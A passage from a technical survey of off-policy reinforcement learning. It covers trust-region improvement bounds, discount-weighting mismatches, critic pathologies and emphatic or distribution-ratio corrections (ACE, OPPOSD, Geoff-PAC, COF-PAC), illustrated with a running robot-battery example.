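Let Ā be the average one-step gain of π′ over the states that π visits, and let g_max be the largest gain or loss in any single state. They proved that

J₀(π_new) − J₀(π) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [Ā − 2αγ g_max/(1 − γ(1 − α))].

The first term is the on-policy prediction, and the second penalizes the change in state frequencies. If Ā is positive, some α > 0 guarantees an improvement, even if π′ is worse than π in some states.

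The guarantee is very cautious. Suppose the robot chooses "go" with probability 10%, and let π′ be the policy that always chooses "go". Then Ā is 0.204, g_max is 0.613, and the bound is positive only for α below about 2.2%, which raises the probability of "go" to at most 12%. Yet the robot could switch to always choosing "go" in a single step, and J₀ would rise from 9.97 to 13.5. The bound can't be much tighter in general, because Kakade and Langford report a two-state problem that attains it for every α.

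Mixing policies is impractical with neural networks, since the agent would have to store every network in the mixture. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any pair of policies. They measure the size of an update by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in a state's action probabilities. If α is now the largest total variation in any state and A_max the largest absolute advantage, the new return is at least the on-policy prediction minus

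4γ A_max α²/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99, this penalty is 39,600 × A_max × α². No one-step gain can exceed 2αA_max, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if α is below (1 − γ)/(2γ), which limits the update to moving about 0.5% of the probability in any state.

Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that such steps would be too small to be useful. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, maximises the on-policy prediction within a "trust region", a limit δ on how far the new policy may move from the old one. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, averaged over the visited states because a separate limit for every state would be impractical. TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk in simulation and to play Atari games from screen images, and its performance tended to improve steadily. The theorem doesn't cover these runs, because it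 uses the largest divergence at any state and requires much smaller steps.

Later bounds replace the worst state with an average. The remainder in *Value Enhancement of Reinforcement Learning via Efficient and Robust Trust Region* (2023) is at most a constant times the square of the average total variation over the old policy's states, if the start distribution gives every state enough probability. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) also uses an average divergence and derives a worst case for TRPO's actual update. The prediction can't be negative, because keeping the old policy is always allowed and scores zero, so only the penalty can cause a loss. The loss is at most

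√(2δ) γ g_max/(1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 1,400 times the largest one-step gain. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for TRPO than its worst-case guarantee is.

*Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) points out that conservative policy iteration, TRPO and its simpler successor PPO all set the ratio of new to old state frequencies to 1, because an algorithm can't compute it in general. This approximation works while the new policy stays close to the one that collected the data.

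The bound still holds when the two policies differ a lot, but it is then of little use. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) states the bound for a behaviour policy μ and a target policy π, using the advantages of μ. In this form it guarantees an improvement over μ, not over the previous version of π. When the battery is high, the operator sends "go" 80% of the time and the robot's policy does so 10% of the time, so α is 0.7. At γ = 0.9 the penalty is 176 × A_max, while the predicted gain is at most 14 × A_max.

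### Discounted values with undiscounted state frequencies

A different mismatch affects on-policy algorithms even when every policy update is small. Most implementations use discounted action values but weight all time steps equally, instead of giving data from time step t the exact weight γ^t. With the exact weights at γ = 0.99, the 500th time step would count less than 1% as much as the first, so the agent would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode.

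Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the equally weighted update need not be the gradient of any objective. Their example has two states with separate parameters. In the first state, the agent continues with probability p₁ or ends the episode. In the second, it earns a reward of 1 with probability p₂. The undiscounted return is p₁p₂ and the discounted return is γp₁p₂. The update for p₁ matches the gradient of the discounted return, which includes the factor γ, but the update for p₂ matches the gradient of the undiscounted return, which doesn't. For any γ below 1, no function has both as its slopes, because its total change would depend on whether p₁ or p₂ changed first.

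Both updates still point upwards in this example. The wrong weights never reverse the direction with a table, but they can when states share parameters. In another example from Nota and Thomas, one parameter sets the probability p of action A in every state, and γ = 0. In the first state, the reward is +1 for action A and −1 for action B. Both actions lead to a second state, where the reward is −2 for A and +2 for B. The episode then ends with a reward of +100 after A or −100 after B.

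Always choosing A gives the highest total, 99. But at γ = 0 the action values include only the immediate reward. The first state contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p), so p falls at every step. The policy approaches "always B", whose total of −99 and discounted return of −1 are both the lowest possible. This happens even though the action values are exact and the data are on-policy.

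The example depends on an extreme discount factor, since any γ above 0.01 would make p rise. But if the final reward came about 460 steps later, the update would also push the total reward toward −99 at γ = 0.99. *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives another example, with aliased states, where undiscounted state weights lead to a much worse policy.

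Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, identified exactly what the update leaves out. The undiscounted return J of an episode can be written as a weighted sum of discounted state values,

J = Σ_s w(s) v_π(s), with w(s) = d₀(s) + (1 − γ) × (expected visits to s after the first step).

The state weights w and the values v_π both depend on the policy, but the update follows only the change in v_π. In the example with the final reward of ±100, nearly all of the benefit of action A comes from a change in w, because A leads to the state with the good final reward. Off-PAC's state weights are fixed, but it ignores how the action values change.

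Tasks that never end have the same difficulty. Sutton and Barto argue that the policy improvement theorem is lost in the continuing discounted setting with function approximation, because raising the discounted value of one state no longer guarantees a better policy in any useful sense. The theorem still holds state by state, but a change that raises every state's value can lower the average reward, as it did for the robot at γ = 0.5. If success is measured by the average value over the states the agent visits, a change in which states it visits can also cancel the gain. They recommend maximising the average reward directly. The state distribution d_π then gives the exact weights, with action values that measure reward above the average.

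### How large is the discount mismatch?

The mismatch shrinks as γ approaches 1. Under its original policy, the robot that can read its battery spends 80% of its time with a low battery in the long run. From a fully charged start, the discounted share of time with a low battery is 65% at γ = 0.9, 78.4% at γ = 0.99 and 79.8% at γ = 0.999. The gap between the two shares therefore falls about tenfold each time 1 − γ does.

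Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If every episode eventually ends or, in tasks that never end, the agent keeps visiting every state, then for any policy the gap between the discounted and undiscounted distributions is at most a constant times 1 − γ. So is the error in the gradient, with a different constant. With small enough steps, the updates keep returning to points where the length of the exact gradient is also at most a constant times 1 − γ. The result applies to neural network policies whose action probabilities change smoothly with the parameters. It doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the gradient can also be small at a poor one. The constants can be large when the agent takes a long time to reach some states.

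Nota derived a similar bound for the undiscounted return of episodes with a maximum length, and showed how to remove the error. If γ rises towards 1 while the step size falls, and 1 − γ shrinks at least as fast as the step size, the updates converge to stationary points of the undiscounted return. However, action values become noisier as γ rises, which is the usual reason for discounting.

Wang and colleagues also compared equal weights with the correct γ^t weights in neural network experiments. They used two small grid tasks and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-link arm, with ten runs per setting. The learning curves generally became more similar as γ rose. At the smaller discount factors, the update with equal weights often learned faster, though the one with γ^t weights improved faster at first in some settings of one grid task. The networks could distinguish all the states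 in these tasks, so the experiments don't test aliased states, which the worst examples depend on.

A large γ does not solve this problem with off-policy data, because it moves the emphatic weights away from how often each state appears in the log and towards how often the target policy visits it in the long run.

### Greedy updates can cycle even with on-policy weights

A policy gradient method takes small steps, whereas many older algorithms jump to the greedy policy for their estimated action values. Kakade and Langford cite a general guarantee that if no estimated state value is wrong by more than e, such a jump lowers the value of any state by at most 2γe/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this bound is 198e.

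*Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (Russo, 2020) compares the two approaches with the same representation. Russo divides the states into aliased groups. Let ε be the largest difference in action value between two states in the same group, for the same action and any policy that the representation allows. Russo measures regret per period, which is 1 − γ times the shortfall from an optimal policy's value.

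If the start distribution gives every group some probability, any stationary point of the exact policy gradient has a regret of at most 2ε per period (the paper's abstract gives ε). Approximate policy iteration, which fits the action values and then acts greedily on them, can end up with a regret of at least γε/(4(1 − γ)), or about 25ε at γ = 0.99. Both methods can represent the same policies, so the difference comes from how they search for a policy.

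In Russo's example, an agent in a chain of states can either move one state closer to a state where staying is free, or stay where it is and pay a cost that rises with distance. Each state is grouped with a twin where staying costs ε less. If the algorithm weights all states equally, it averages the two and underestimates the cost of staying in the more expensive twin by ε/2, which is just enough to make staying look as good as moving. In a simulation with 200 states, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, approximate policy iteration found the optimal policy in its second round, then got worse and ended up cycling forever between two poor policies. At the far end of the chain, staying costs about 31 per period, even though twins differ by at most 1.

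In this example the agent never returns to a twin after leaving it, so on-policy weights would give the twins little influence and largely remove the error. Russo therefore built a second chain to test on-policy weights alone. Here, staying makes the agent alternate between a state and its twin, and staying has a lower cost in one of them. A policy that moves on rarely visits the higher-cost twin, so the estimate for staying comes almost entirely from the lower-cost one. Once the greedy policy chooses to stay, the agent spends half its time in the higher-cost twin. In simulations with 400 states, the algorithm again cycled between poor policies, even though its state weights matched the current policy in every round.

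Russo also proved that approximate policy iteration becomes a policy gradient method if it uses on-policy weights and moves only part of the way to the greedy policy. On-policy weights give the correct first-order effect of a policy change, and small steps keep those weights accurate for the next policy. The bound of 2ε relies on grouped states, where the algorithm can adjust one group without affecting any other. Russo notes that linear models are more rigid, and earlier guarantees for them include an extra factor for the mismatch between state distributions.

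### Critics that are accurate only on visited states

The proof that on-policy weights are safe assumes exact action values. In practice a critic estimates them, and an on-policy critic is accurate mainly in the states the policy visits. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) shows how this can go wrong even if the critic has no error in those states.

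Their examples have a single choice between a left path with a total reward of 0 and a right path with a total reward of 2. Each path has two further states, and the first state on each path shares a value with the second state on the other. An agent that always takes one path can learn exact values for it, but these values also determine the estimates for the other path. The three examples differ only in the order of the rewards along each path.

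| Example | Estimates after always going left (left / right) | Estimates after always going right (left / right) | Result of greedy updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | 0 / 1 | 3 / 2 | Alternates between left and right |
| Two resting points | 0 / −1 | −1 / 2 | Keeps whichever path it tries first |
| Worst case | 0 / −1 | 3 / 2 | Always ends up going left |

In the worst case, when the agent follows the right path, the critic correctly values it at 2 but values the left path at 3, because the first state on the left shares its value with a state that is worth 3. The agent then switches to the left path, finds that it is worth 0, and now estimates the right path at −1. The algorithm always leaves the optimal policy, even though the agent can follow it and the critic can evaluate it perfectly.

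Gradual updates don't solve this problem. Young and Sutton ran Q-learning and two versions of actor-critic with a small step size, 30 times each per example. All three methods ended at the worse policy in the worst case. In the oscillation example, Q-learning kept alternating, while the actor-critic methods settled on a mixture of the two paths. DQN, a neural network version of Q-learning, had similar trouble with two hidden units and distinguishable states. In the worst case it usually settled on the worse policy, though 7 of the 30 runs alternated instead. With four hidden units, it eventually performed well on all three examples.

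In Russo's positive result, the critic fits action values that are grouped in the same way as the policy, with on-policy weights, so the remaining error cancels exactly in the gradient for every policy change that the representation allows. Young and Sutton's actor-critic methods instead choose between the two paths using estimated values of the next states, where the errors don't cancel. A policy gradient method that uses observed returns instead of a critic avoids all three failures, but its estimates are noisier, which is the main reason to use a critic.

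The same weakness limits the trust-region guarantees. Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Critics*, point out that those guarantees assume accurate values for every state-action pair, which function approximation can't provide. They change the critic instead. Each round, it chooses the action-value estimate that lies as far as possible from the previous one, subject to two conditions in every state:

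- The new estimate is at least as high as the old one.
- It is no higher than the expected reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, under the current policy.

The second condition ensures that the estimate never exceeds the policy's true value. The first ensures that this lower bound never falls from one round to the next, even with fully greedy updates. The true value can still fall, but never below the bound. The bound may be far below the true value. It stops rising if the representation contains no better estimate that meets both conditions. The practical version replaces the conditions with penalties, which the theorem doesn't cover. In simple control tasks such as balancing a pole, its estimates stayed below the true values, and it performed at least as well as the methods it was compared with.

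### States that the agent stops visiting

An on-policy learner with exact values and small steps can still be extremely slow. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. An agent that starts by acting at random needs more than 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal for the first time. Until then, the estimated gradient is zero.

Their second example uses only two states and a tabular softmax policy. The agent starts by spending 20% of its time in state j. As it learns to collect a reward in the other state, i, it stays in i more, so it visits j less and learns more slowly in j. The share of time in j falls as low as one in ten million, and the average reward plateaus at 1 for a very long time.

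Kakade and Langford's solution is to restart the agent from a more even spread of states, so that rarely visited states also get some weight. This is harmless with a table, but with shared parameters the best available policy for the chosen start states may perform poorly from the real start states.

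## How can the state weighting be corrected, and at what cost?

The exact gradient of J_μ weights each state by m(s), but the log contains states in proportion to d_μ(s). An algorithm can correct the mismatch by multiplying every actor update by m(s)/d_μ(s). For the robot that can't read its battery, with a policy that sends "go" 10% of the time, this factor is 24.3 when the battery is high and 6.4 when it is low.

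We can calculate these factors because we know the robot's transition probabilities. A learning algorithm has only the log, which doesn't show where the target policy would go, so it has to estimate them. Imani and colleagues proposed ACE (actor-critic with emphatic weightings) together with the exact gradient, and Maei proposed Gradient-AC in the same year. *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) introduced OPPOSD, and *Generalized Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Zhang, Boehmer and Whiteson, 2019) introduced Geoff-PAC. Zhang and colleagues introduced COF-PAC in their 2020 paper on convergence. The five algorithms do not all maximise the same objective.

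| Algorithm | Objective | What it estimates besides values |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | J_μ, or J₀ with a different interest signal | m(s)/d_μ(s) |
| Gradient-AC | J_μ, computed from a linear critic | m(s)/d_μ(s) and its effect on earlier steps |
| COF-PAC | J_μ | m(s)/d_μ(s), with a linear function |
| OPPOSD | J₀ | η_π(s)/η_μ(s) |
| Geoff-PAC | Values averaged over a distribution between d_μ and d_π | The ratio of that distribution to d_μ, and how the distribution changes with θ |

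### The emphatic trace

ACE adds one number to Off-PAC, a trace F_t that it updates at every time step:

F_t = γ_t ρ_{t−1} F_{t−1} + i_t

Here ρ_{t−1} is the importance sampling ratio π/μ for the previous action, and γ_t is the discount on the transition into the current state, which is zero when a new episode begins. The interest i_t sets how much the current state counts in the objective. With i_t = 1 everywhere, the objective is J_μ. The actor's update is then

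θ ← θ + α ρ_t F_t δ_t ∇log π(A_t|S_t),

which is Off-PAC's update times F_t.

The trace F is large when the agent reached the current state through actions that π takes more often than μ does. In the three-state problem with p = 0.9, F is 1 in S0. Action A0 leads to S1 and has a ratio of 0.9/0.25 = 3.6, so F is 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 there. Action A1 leads to S2 and has a ratio of 0.1/0.75 = 0.133, so F is 1 + 0.133 = 1.133 there. Multiplying these values by the two states' shares of the log, 0.125 and 0.375, gives their emphatic weights, 0.575 and 0.425.

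The same thing happens on average in any problem. The log contains the transition from s to s′ through action a with frequency d_μ(s)μ(a|s)P(s′|s, a), and the ratio replaces μ(a|s) with π(a|s). If f(s) is the average trace over visits to s, then

d_μ(s′)f(s′) = d_μ(s′)i(s′) + γ Σ_s d_μ(s)f(s)P_π(s′|s).

This is the recursion that defines the emphatic weighting, so d_μ(s)f(s) = m(s). The argument holds only if the behaviour policy has run for a long time and the target policy stays fixed. A learning actor breaks the second condition because each update changes the target policy, while the trace still contains ratios from earlier versions.

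### Four waits in a row

Suppose the operator, who sends "go" 80% of the time on a high battery, happens to send "wait" four times in succession. The target policy waits 90% of the time, so each wait has a ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and "go" has a ratio of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. With γ = 0.9 and a trace that starts at 1, the log gives:

| Period | Battery | Trace F | Operator's command | Next trace = 1 + F × |
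|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 1.0 | Wait | 4.05 |
| 2 | High | 5.1 | Wait | 4.05 |
| 3 | High | 21.5 | Wait | 4.05 |
| 4 | High | 87.9 | Wait | 4.05 |
| 5 | High | 356.9 | Go | 0.11 |
| 6 | Low | 41.2 | | |

The fifth update counts 357 times as much as the first, although both come from the same state, where the correct factor is 24.3. The average is still correct because the operator sends four waits in a row only once in 625 tries. The trace is below 24.3 in most high-battery periods, and a few very large values raise the average to 24.3.

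For this robot, the trace has infinite variance. A run with one more wait is a fifth as likely, but its trace is about 4 times as large and the square of its trace about 16 times as large. Each extra wait therefore multiplies the contribution to the average by 0.2 × 4.05 = 0.81, but the contribution to the average square by 0.2 × 16.4 = 3.3. Zhang and colleagues note that the trace can have unbounded variance in general, and cite Sutton and Barto's remark that consistent results are nearly impossible to get when the trace is used for value learning on a standard off-policy test problem.

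Old ratios bias the trace. If the target policy changes from sending "go" 10% of the time to 50%, the ratio for waiting on a high battery falls to 2.5, and the same four waits should produce a trace of 45, but the stored value stays at 357. A policy rarely changes that much in four steps, and γ shrinks the influence of old ratios, but the error can build up in long episodes.

### Choosing the objective through the interest

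Graves and colleagues show that ACE can also maximise the start-state return J₀ without estimating a state distribution. They set the interest i_t to 1 on the first step of each episode and to 0 afterwards. The average interest in a state is then proportional to d₀(s)/d_μ(s), so the excursion objective weights states in proportion to d₀ instead of d_μ.

The trace becomes γ^t times the product of all the ratios since the episode began. If π = μ, this is γ^t, the weight that most on-policy programs leave out. Off-policy, the product can vanish or explode, so some episodes barely affect the policy after the first few steps. Off-PAC weights each update by the current interest alone, so with this interest signal it would learn only from the first step of each episode.

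An agent that will launch a policy only in certain states can also set the interest to 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere.

### Mixing the semi-gradient with the full gradient

The semi-gradient is biased but has much less variance, so both ACE papers allow a compromise. They replace F_t in the actor's update with

M_t = (1 − κ) i_t + κ F_t.

With κ = 0 this is Off-PAC, and with κ = 1 it is the full correction. (Imani and colleagues write λ_a for κ, and Graves and colleagues write η.)

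In the three-state problem, the average update for x, the probability of A0 in the aliased states, becomes

−0.125 + κ(1.5p − 0.5).

The update for p doesn't depend on κ. Reaching the best policy involves raising x, which the update does only when p is above 1/3 + 1/(12κ). Imani and colleagues tested five values of κ in the runs that started from equal probabilities.

| κ | The update raises x when p is above | Result of the published runs |
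|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | Reached the optimum |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | Reached the optimum |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Reached the optimum |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | Improved on the start but fell short of the optimum |
| 0 | Never | Settled on the poorer policy |

Judging from the formula, the result for 0.25 appears not to have been a true resting point. From equal probabilities, the average update lowers x slightly until p passes 0.67 and then raises it, but at most a seventh as fast as the full gradient would. Slow learning, or some noisy runs that ended at the worse policy, could explain the shortfall. Even in this tiny problem, large values of κ needed small, carefully tuned step sizes. The pattern was the same with a learned critic.

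Graves and colleagues suggest κ = 0.1 as a default, but this is too small in their own counterexample. There, for any κ up to 1/8, the update lowers x whatever the value of p, so the learner ends at the same poor policy as Off-PAC. A partial correction can therefore fail to help at all, and how large κ must be depends on the problem.

### Longer episodes

The three-state problem is an easy test of the trace because only one action precedes each aliased state. Imani and colleagues tested it on longer episodes by putting two long chains of states before the aliased pair, for eleven states in total. The behaviour policy again takes A0 a quarter of the time. If the target policy always takes A0, every A0 in the log multiplies the trace by 4 and every A1 resets it to 1.

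They also ran an actor with the exact emphatic weights, which was possible only because they knew the transition probabilities. Both actors used exact state values, so any difference came from the weights. Performance improved as κ rose, but even at κ = 1 the actor using the trace performed much worse than the one with exact weights, and its ten runs varied more. In the continuous-action version of the three-state problem, ACE with the trace did no better than plain DPG at any κ, although exact weights led to the better policy.

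### Learning the weights

The trace is a single sample of the emphatic factor. An algorithm can instead learn a function f(s) for its average, just as a critic learns the average return. After each transition, Graves and colleagues move f(S_t) towards

i_t + γ_t ρ_{t−1} f(S_{t−1}).

This is the usual value-learning update run backwards, with the previous state in place of the next one. It contains one ratio instead of a product of ratios. Once f is accurate, the robot's target is about 100 after a wait on a high battery and 3.7 after a "go", and it can't exceed 100. The algorithm can train f on old records from a replay buffer, whereas the trace requires an unbroken sequence of steps.

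Learning the weight function f introduces a new source of bias, which can be worst where the correction matters. If f uses the same features as the policy, it must give aliased states the same factor. In the three-state problem at p = 0.9, that factor would be the average trace over S1 and S2, which is 2. The update for x would be 2 × (−0.125) = −0.25, while the exact gradient is +0.725. S1 and S2 would have the same relative weights as in the log, so the update would still point the wrong way. Learned weights can correct the trade-off between aliased states only if the weight function can distinguish them. The trace doesn't have this limitation, because it depends on the path and not on the features.

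### Results on three larger tasks

Graves and colleagues compared the trace, the learned weights and Off-PAC on three tasks, two of them from the Off-PAC experiments. In mountain car, the behaviour policy is again random and rarely reaches the top of the hill. In Puddle World, the continuous grid world, the behaviour policy here mostly moves north and east. Both tasks used coarse features, so distant states shared parameters. All versions of ACE used κ = 1, so these experiments don't test the suggested default of 0.1. After searching over step sizes, they reran the best settings 100 times on Puddle World and 30 times on mountain car, and scored the policies on both J_μ and J₀.

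ACE with learned weights did as well as or better than Off-PAC and ACE with the trace for both objectives and both critics tested. On Mountain Car, it also learned faster than the trace version, with less variance, and tolerated a wider range of step sizes. But on Puddle World, it diverged at some step sizes with one of the critics. This can happen because its update for f is itself a semi-gradient.

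In Puddle World, the trace's variance was a larger problem than its bias. Graves and colleagues built an impractical version that recomputed every ratio in the trace with the current policy, which removes the bias but not the variance. It did significantly better than the ordinary trace only on J_μ, and then only early in training with one of the critics.

Signalling interest only at the start of each episode usually made learning worse on these two tasks, even when performance was measured by J₀. On mountain car, the random behaviour policy produces very long episodes, and the trace shrinks until the updates have no meaningful effect. The learned weights worked better than the trace with this signal.

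The third task, Virtual Office, reproduces the structure of the counterexample with images. The agent sees a 3 × 3 patch of coloured squares, and two rooms look identical. The best corner is worth 1 in one room and 0.5 in the other, and the two corners lie in opposite directions. The behaviour policy visits the poorer room more often. ACE with learned weights and start-of-episode interest was again as good as or better than the alternatives in most comparisons, but its advantage was small when Graves and colleagues measured J₀. With one critic, Off-PAC learned fastest at first, then fell behind, but finished with a comparable policy. With the other, ACE with the trace may have ended ahead of ACE with learned weights, but it varied too much between runs for the difference to be significant.

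The correction gives consistent but modest gains in these experiments, even in Virtual Office, which was designed to make the semi-gradient fail. One possible reason the gains are modest there is that the learned weights are computed from the same image patches the policy uses, so they can't fully distinguish the two rooms.

### Estimating the ratio of state distributions

OPPOSD maximises the start-state return, whose gradient weights states by the discounted visitation η_π. It multiplies each update by an estimate of w(s) = η_π(s)/η_μ(s), and samples the log so that later steps count less. For the robot that can read its battery, η_π puts 65% of its weight on the low-battery state and η_μ puts 18% there, so w is 3.6 when the battery is low and 0.42 when it is high.

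The estimate relies on a balance that the correct ratio must satisfy in every state:

η_μ(s′)w(s′) = (1 − γ)d₀(s′) + γ Σ_s η_μ(s)w(s)P_π(s′|s)

The weighted share of s′ must equal its share of starts plus the weighted flow into it under π. Liu and colleagues train a neural network for w to minimize the worst violation of this balance over a family of test functions for which the worst case has a formula. The procedure uses one action ratio at a time, so it avoids the product in the trace, but they note that the variance can still be as high in the worst case. With interest only at the start of each episode, the factor in ACE is proportional to η_π(s)/d_μ(s), so the two methods estimate nearly the same quantity.

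Their example of a failure differs from the three-state problem. The behaviour policy acts at random, and two aliased states share a probability α of going left. The best value is α = 1, and the true gradient is (1 + α)/4, which is always positive. Off-PAC's gradient is zero for every α, even with an exact critic, so its policy never changes.

A ratio of state distributions is undefined in states that the log never visits. Liu and colleagues handle this by treating any action missing from the log as a step into a dead end with no reward. Since their rewards are never negative, this can only make a policy look worse than it is. An optimal policy keeps its true value if the log covers the states and actions that policy uses, so the log doesn't have to cover every intermediate policy the learner passes through.

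They prove that, over K updates, the average squared length of the gradient is at most 2V_max/K, where V_max bounds the action values, plus a term that grows with the squared errors in w and in the critic. This error term also grows as the smallest action probability in the data shrinks. Without errors, the average would approach zero as K grows. The theorem does not bound the errors themselves, and Zhang and colleagues objected in 2020 that nobody had shown that ratio estimates such as w converge while the policy keeps changing.

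Liu and colleagues tested OPPOSD on two fixed logs. One contains 500 attempts to balance a pole, made by a random policy that scores 22 out of 200. The other contains 1,000 simulated courses of HIV treatment, chosen by a partly trained, partly random policy. They gave Off-PAC the same networks, critic and starting policy, so only the state weights differed. Over ten runs per task, the two methods performed similarly at first, while the learned policy still resembled the behaviour policy. OPPOSD then did better on both tasks, and on the HIV task Off-PAC barely improved on its starting policy. This is the clearest evidence in this group of papers that correcting the weights can matter with neural networks, though it comes from only two simulators. Results varied considerably from run to run, so Liu and colleagues used a separate off-policy estimate to pick the best policy. The estimate's correlation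 with true performance was 0.80 on one dataset and 0.71 on another.

Graves and colleagues list Kallus and Uehara's *Statistically Efficient Off-Policy Policy Gradients* (2020) as a related approach for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They object to this family of methods because starting values and limits on what the function can represent can badly bias the estimated distributions.

Another approach is to keep the mismatch small. *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift* (2019) adds a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the state distributions of the learned and behaviour policies, to avoid the variance of an estimated ratio. However, a strong penalty keeps the learner close to the behaviour policy, even when a much better policy would visit very different states.

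### An objective between the log and deployment

For tasks that never end, Zhang and colleagues also prefer to weight states by d_π, because J_μ can be a poor guide to how a policy will perform when deployed. Their example has one decision, between an inner and an outer loop, with γ = 0.6. The inner loop has the higher value at the decision point, so it maximises J_μ, but the outer loop passes through the most valuable state and has the higher average reward. The policy is a table, so this disagreement comes entirely from the objective, not from shared parameters.

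Their counterfactual objective averages the values v_π over the long-run state distribution of a hypothetical agent. At each step, this agent follows π with probability γ̂ and otherwise jumps to a state drawn from the log. The distribution is d_μ at γ̂ = 0, which makes the objective J_μ, and d_π at γ̂ = 1. For the robot that can read its battery, the share of time on a low battery is 20% at γ̂ = 0, 27% at 0.2, 69% at 0.9 and 80% at 1.

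Because this distribution depends on π, the product rule gives the gradient two terms. One is an emphatic gradient in which the interest is the ratio of the new distribution to d_μ. The other measures how changing the policy shifts the distribution. Geoff-PAC estimates the second term with a trace that has one entry per policy parameter, which it needs in addition to a critic, a learned ratio and a scalar trace.

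Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting update is unbiased in the long run if the policy is fixed, γ̂ < 1, and the ratio and the values are exact, but they leave convergence as an open problem. In the two-loop example, Geoff-PAC with γ̂ = 0.9 learned to stay in the outer loop, while ACE learned to stay in the inner one, as their objectives imply.

They also tested Geoff-PAC with neural networks on five simulated robots, with ten runs on each, using data from a random policy. Geoff-PAC clearly beat Off-PAC and ACE on three robots and matched them on the other two. But the ACE baseline used κ = 0, because they had found ACE insensitive to κ on one robot. With an interest of 1 everywhere, ACE with κ = 0 is the same update as Off-PAC, so the comparison doesn't test the full emphatic correction. Geoff-PAC used γ̂ = 0.2, which puts its objective much closer to J_μ than to the deployment objective.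 *Variance-Reduced Off-Policy Memory-Efficient Policy Search* (2020), a later paper on reducing the noise in such updates, described Geoff-PAC as state of the art.

### Proofs of convergence

Maei defines the objective as the average of the critic's value estimates over d_μ, where the critic is linear in its features. Gradient-AC uses the same trace as ACE, plus a second one that credits earlier actions for later errors:

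ψ_t = F_t ∇log π(A_t|S_t) + γρ_{t−1}ψ_{t−1}

The actor's parameters then change by ρ_t δ_t ψ_t times a step size. Maei proves that the parameters converge with probability 1 to the stable points of gradient ascent on this objective. He ran no experiments on control tasks.

Zhang and colleagues criticise both the objective and the proof. They argue that the critic's average can be an arbitrarily poor stand-in for J_μ, so the best policy depends on the critic's features. This can happen with linear critics in general, but not with Gradient-AC's critic once it has converged. That critic is a least-squares fit of the true values, weighted by d_μ, and Maei requires one feature that always equals 1. The errors of such a fit average to zero under d_μ, so the average estimate equals J_μ exactly. Zhang and colleagues' other objections are harder to answer. The proof needs the critic to keep up with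 a changing policy, and they show this only for a critic with an extra regularisation term. The traces also have the same variance problem as in ACE.

COF-PAC replaces the trace with a learned linear function for m(s)/d_μ(s). Unlike the weight update of Graves and colleagues, this function's update follows the gradient of an error measure, so it does not diverge in the same way. A second linear function estimates the action values. A small penalty on large parameters lets both functions track a policy that changes slowly enough. The policy can be nonlinear.

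The theorem guarantees only that COF-PAC's parameters keep returning to the region where the exact gradient is no larger than the error in the estimated gradient, not that they reach the best policy or even a stationary point of J_μ. This region is close to the true stationary points if the features represent the emphatic factors and the action values well, but it can be large otherwise. Zhang and colleagues bound the error only for target policies that stay fairly close to the behaviour policy, and they describe the bound as loose.

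On a seven-state problem, the learned function estimated the emphatic factor more accurately than the trace did with all four feature sets tested, including one with aliased states. On a simulated robot arm, COF-PAC learned faster than ACE over 30 runs and was more stable than TD3, a deep method that ignores the state weights. The theorem doesn't cover the robot experiment, which used neural networks for all the estimates and a semi-gradient update for the weights.

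They also report that value learning in the seven-state problem made no visible progress with either the trace or the learned weights when the target policy always took an action that the behaviour policy took one time in seven.

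## Why do deep off-policy methods often work without the correction?

The most widely used off-policy algorithms for robot control, DDPG, TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC), leave out the emphatic weights. They average their policy updates over the states in a store of past experience, yet they learn to make simulated robots run. The usual explanations are that a large network can choose good actions in every state at once, that the stored data are mostly recent, and that the update may improve some other sensible objective. Each explanation holds only under certain conditions.

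### What the actor averages over

The tutorial *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes the standard training loop on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. After every step, the agent stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer that keeps the latest 100,000 records. It then draws 256 records at random to update the critic and the actor.

The actor's update uses only the states from these records. In each state, the agent draws a new action from its current policy and makes that action more likely if the critic's estimate of its value is above the policy's average. The update needs no importance sampling because the action comes from the current policy. The states still come from older policies, so the behaviour policy μ is in effect a mixture of all the policies that filled the buffer, and d_μ(s) is the share of s in the buffer. The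 average update is therefore Off-PAC's semi-gradient, with the critic's estimates in place of exact action values.

DDPG and TD3 use the deterministic policy gradient (DPG). Its state gradient g(s) is the slope of the action value with respect to the action, taken at the policy's action π(s) and multiplied by ∇π(s). Silver and colleagues introduced DPG in 2014 and proved that averaging g(s) over the policy's own discounted visitation gives the exact gradient of the return. Their off-policy version averages over d_μ instead and drops the term for the change in action values, as Off-PAC does.

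### What the improvement lemmas cover

Silver and colleagues justified dropping that term by pointing to the argument of Degris and colleagues, which holds only for tabular policies. SAC has a lemma of its own, for rewards that include an entropy bonus with coefficient τ. In their 2018 paper on SAC, Haarnoja and colleagues define the new policy state by state, as the one in the allowed class that maximises

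E_{a∼π′}[q_π(s, a) − τ log π′(a|s)],

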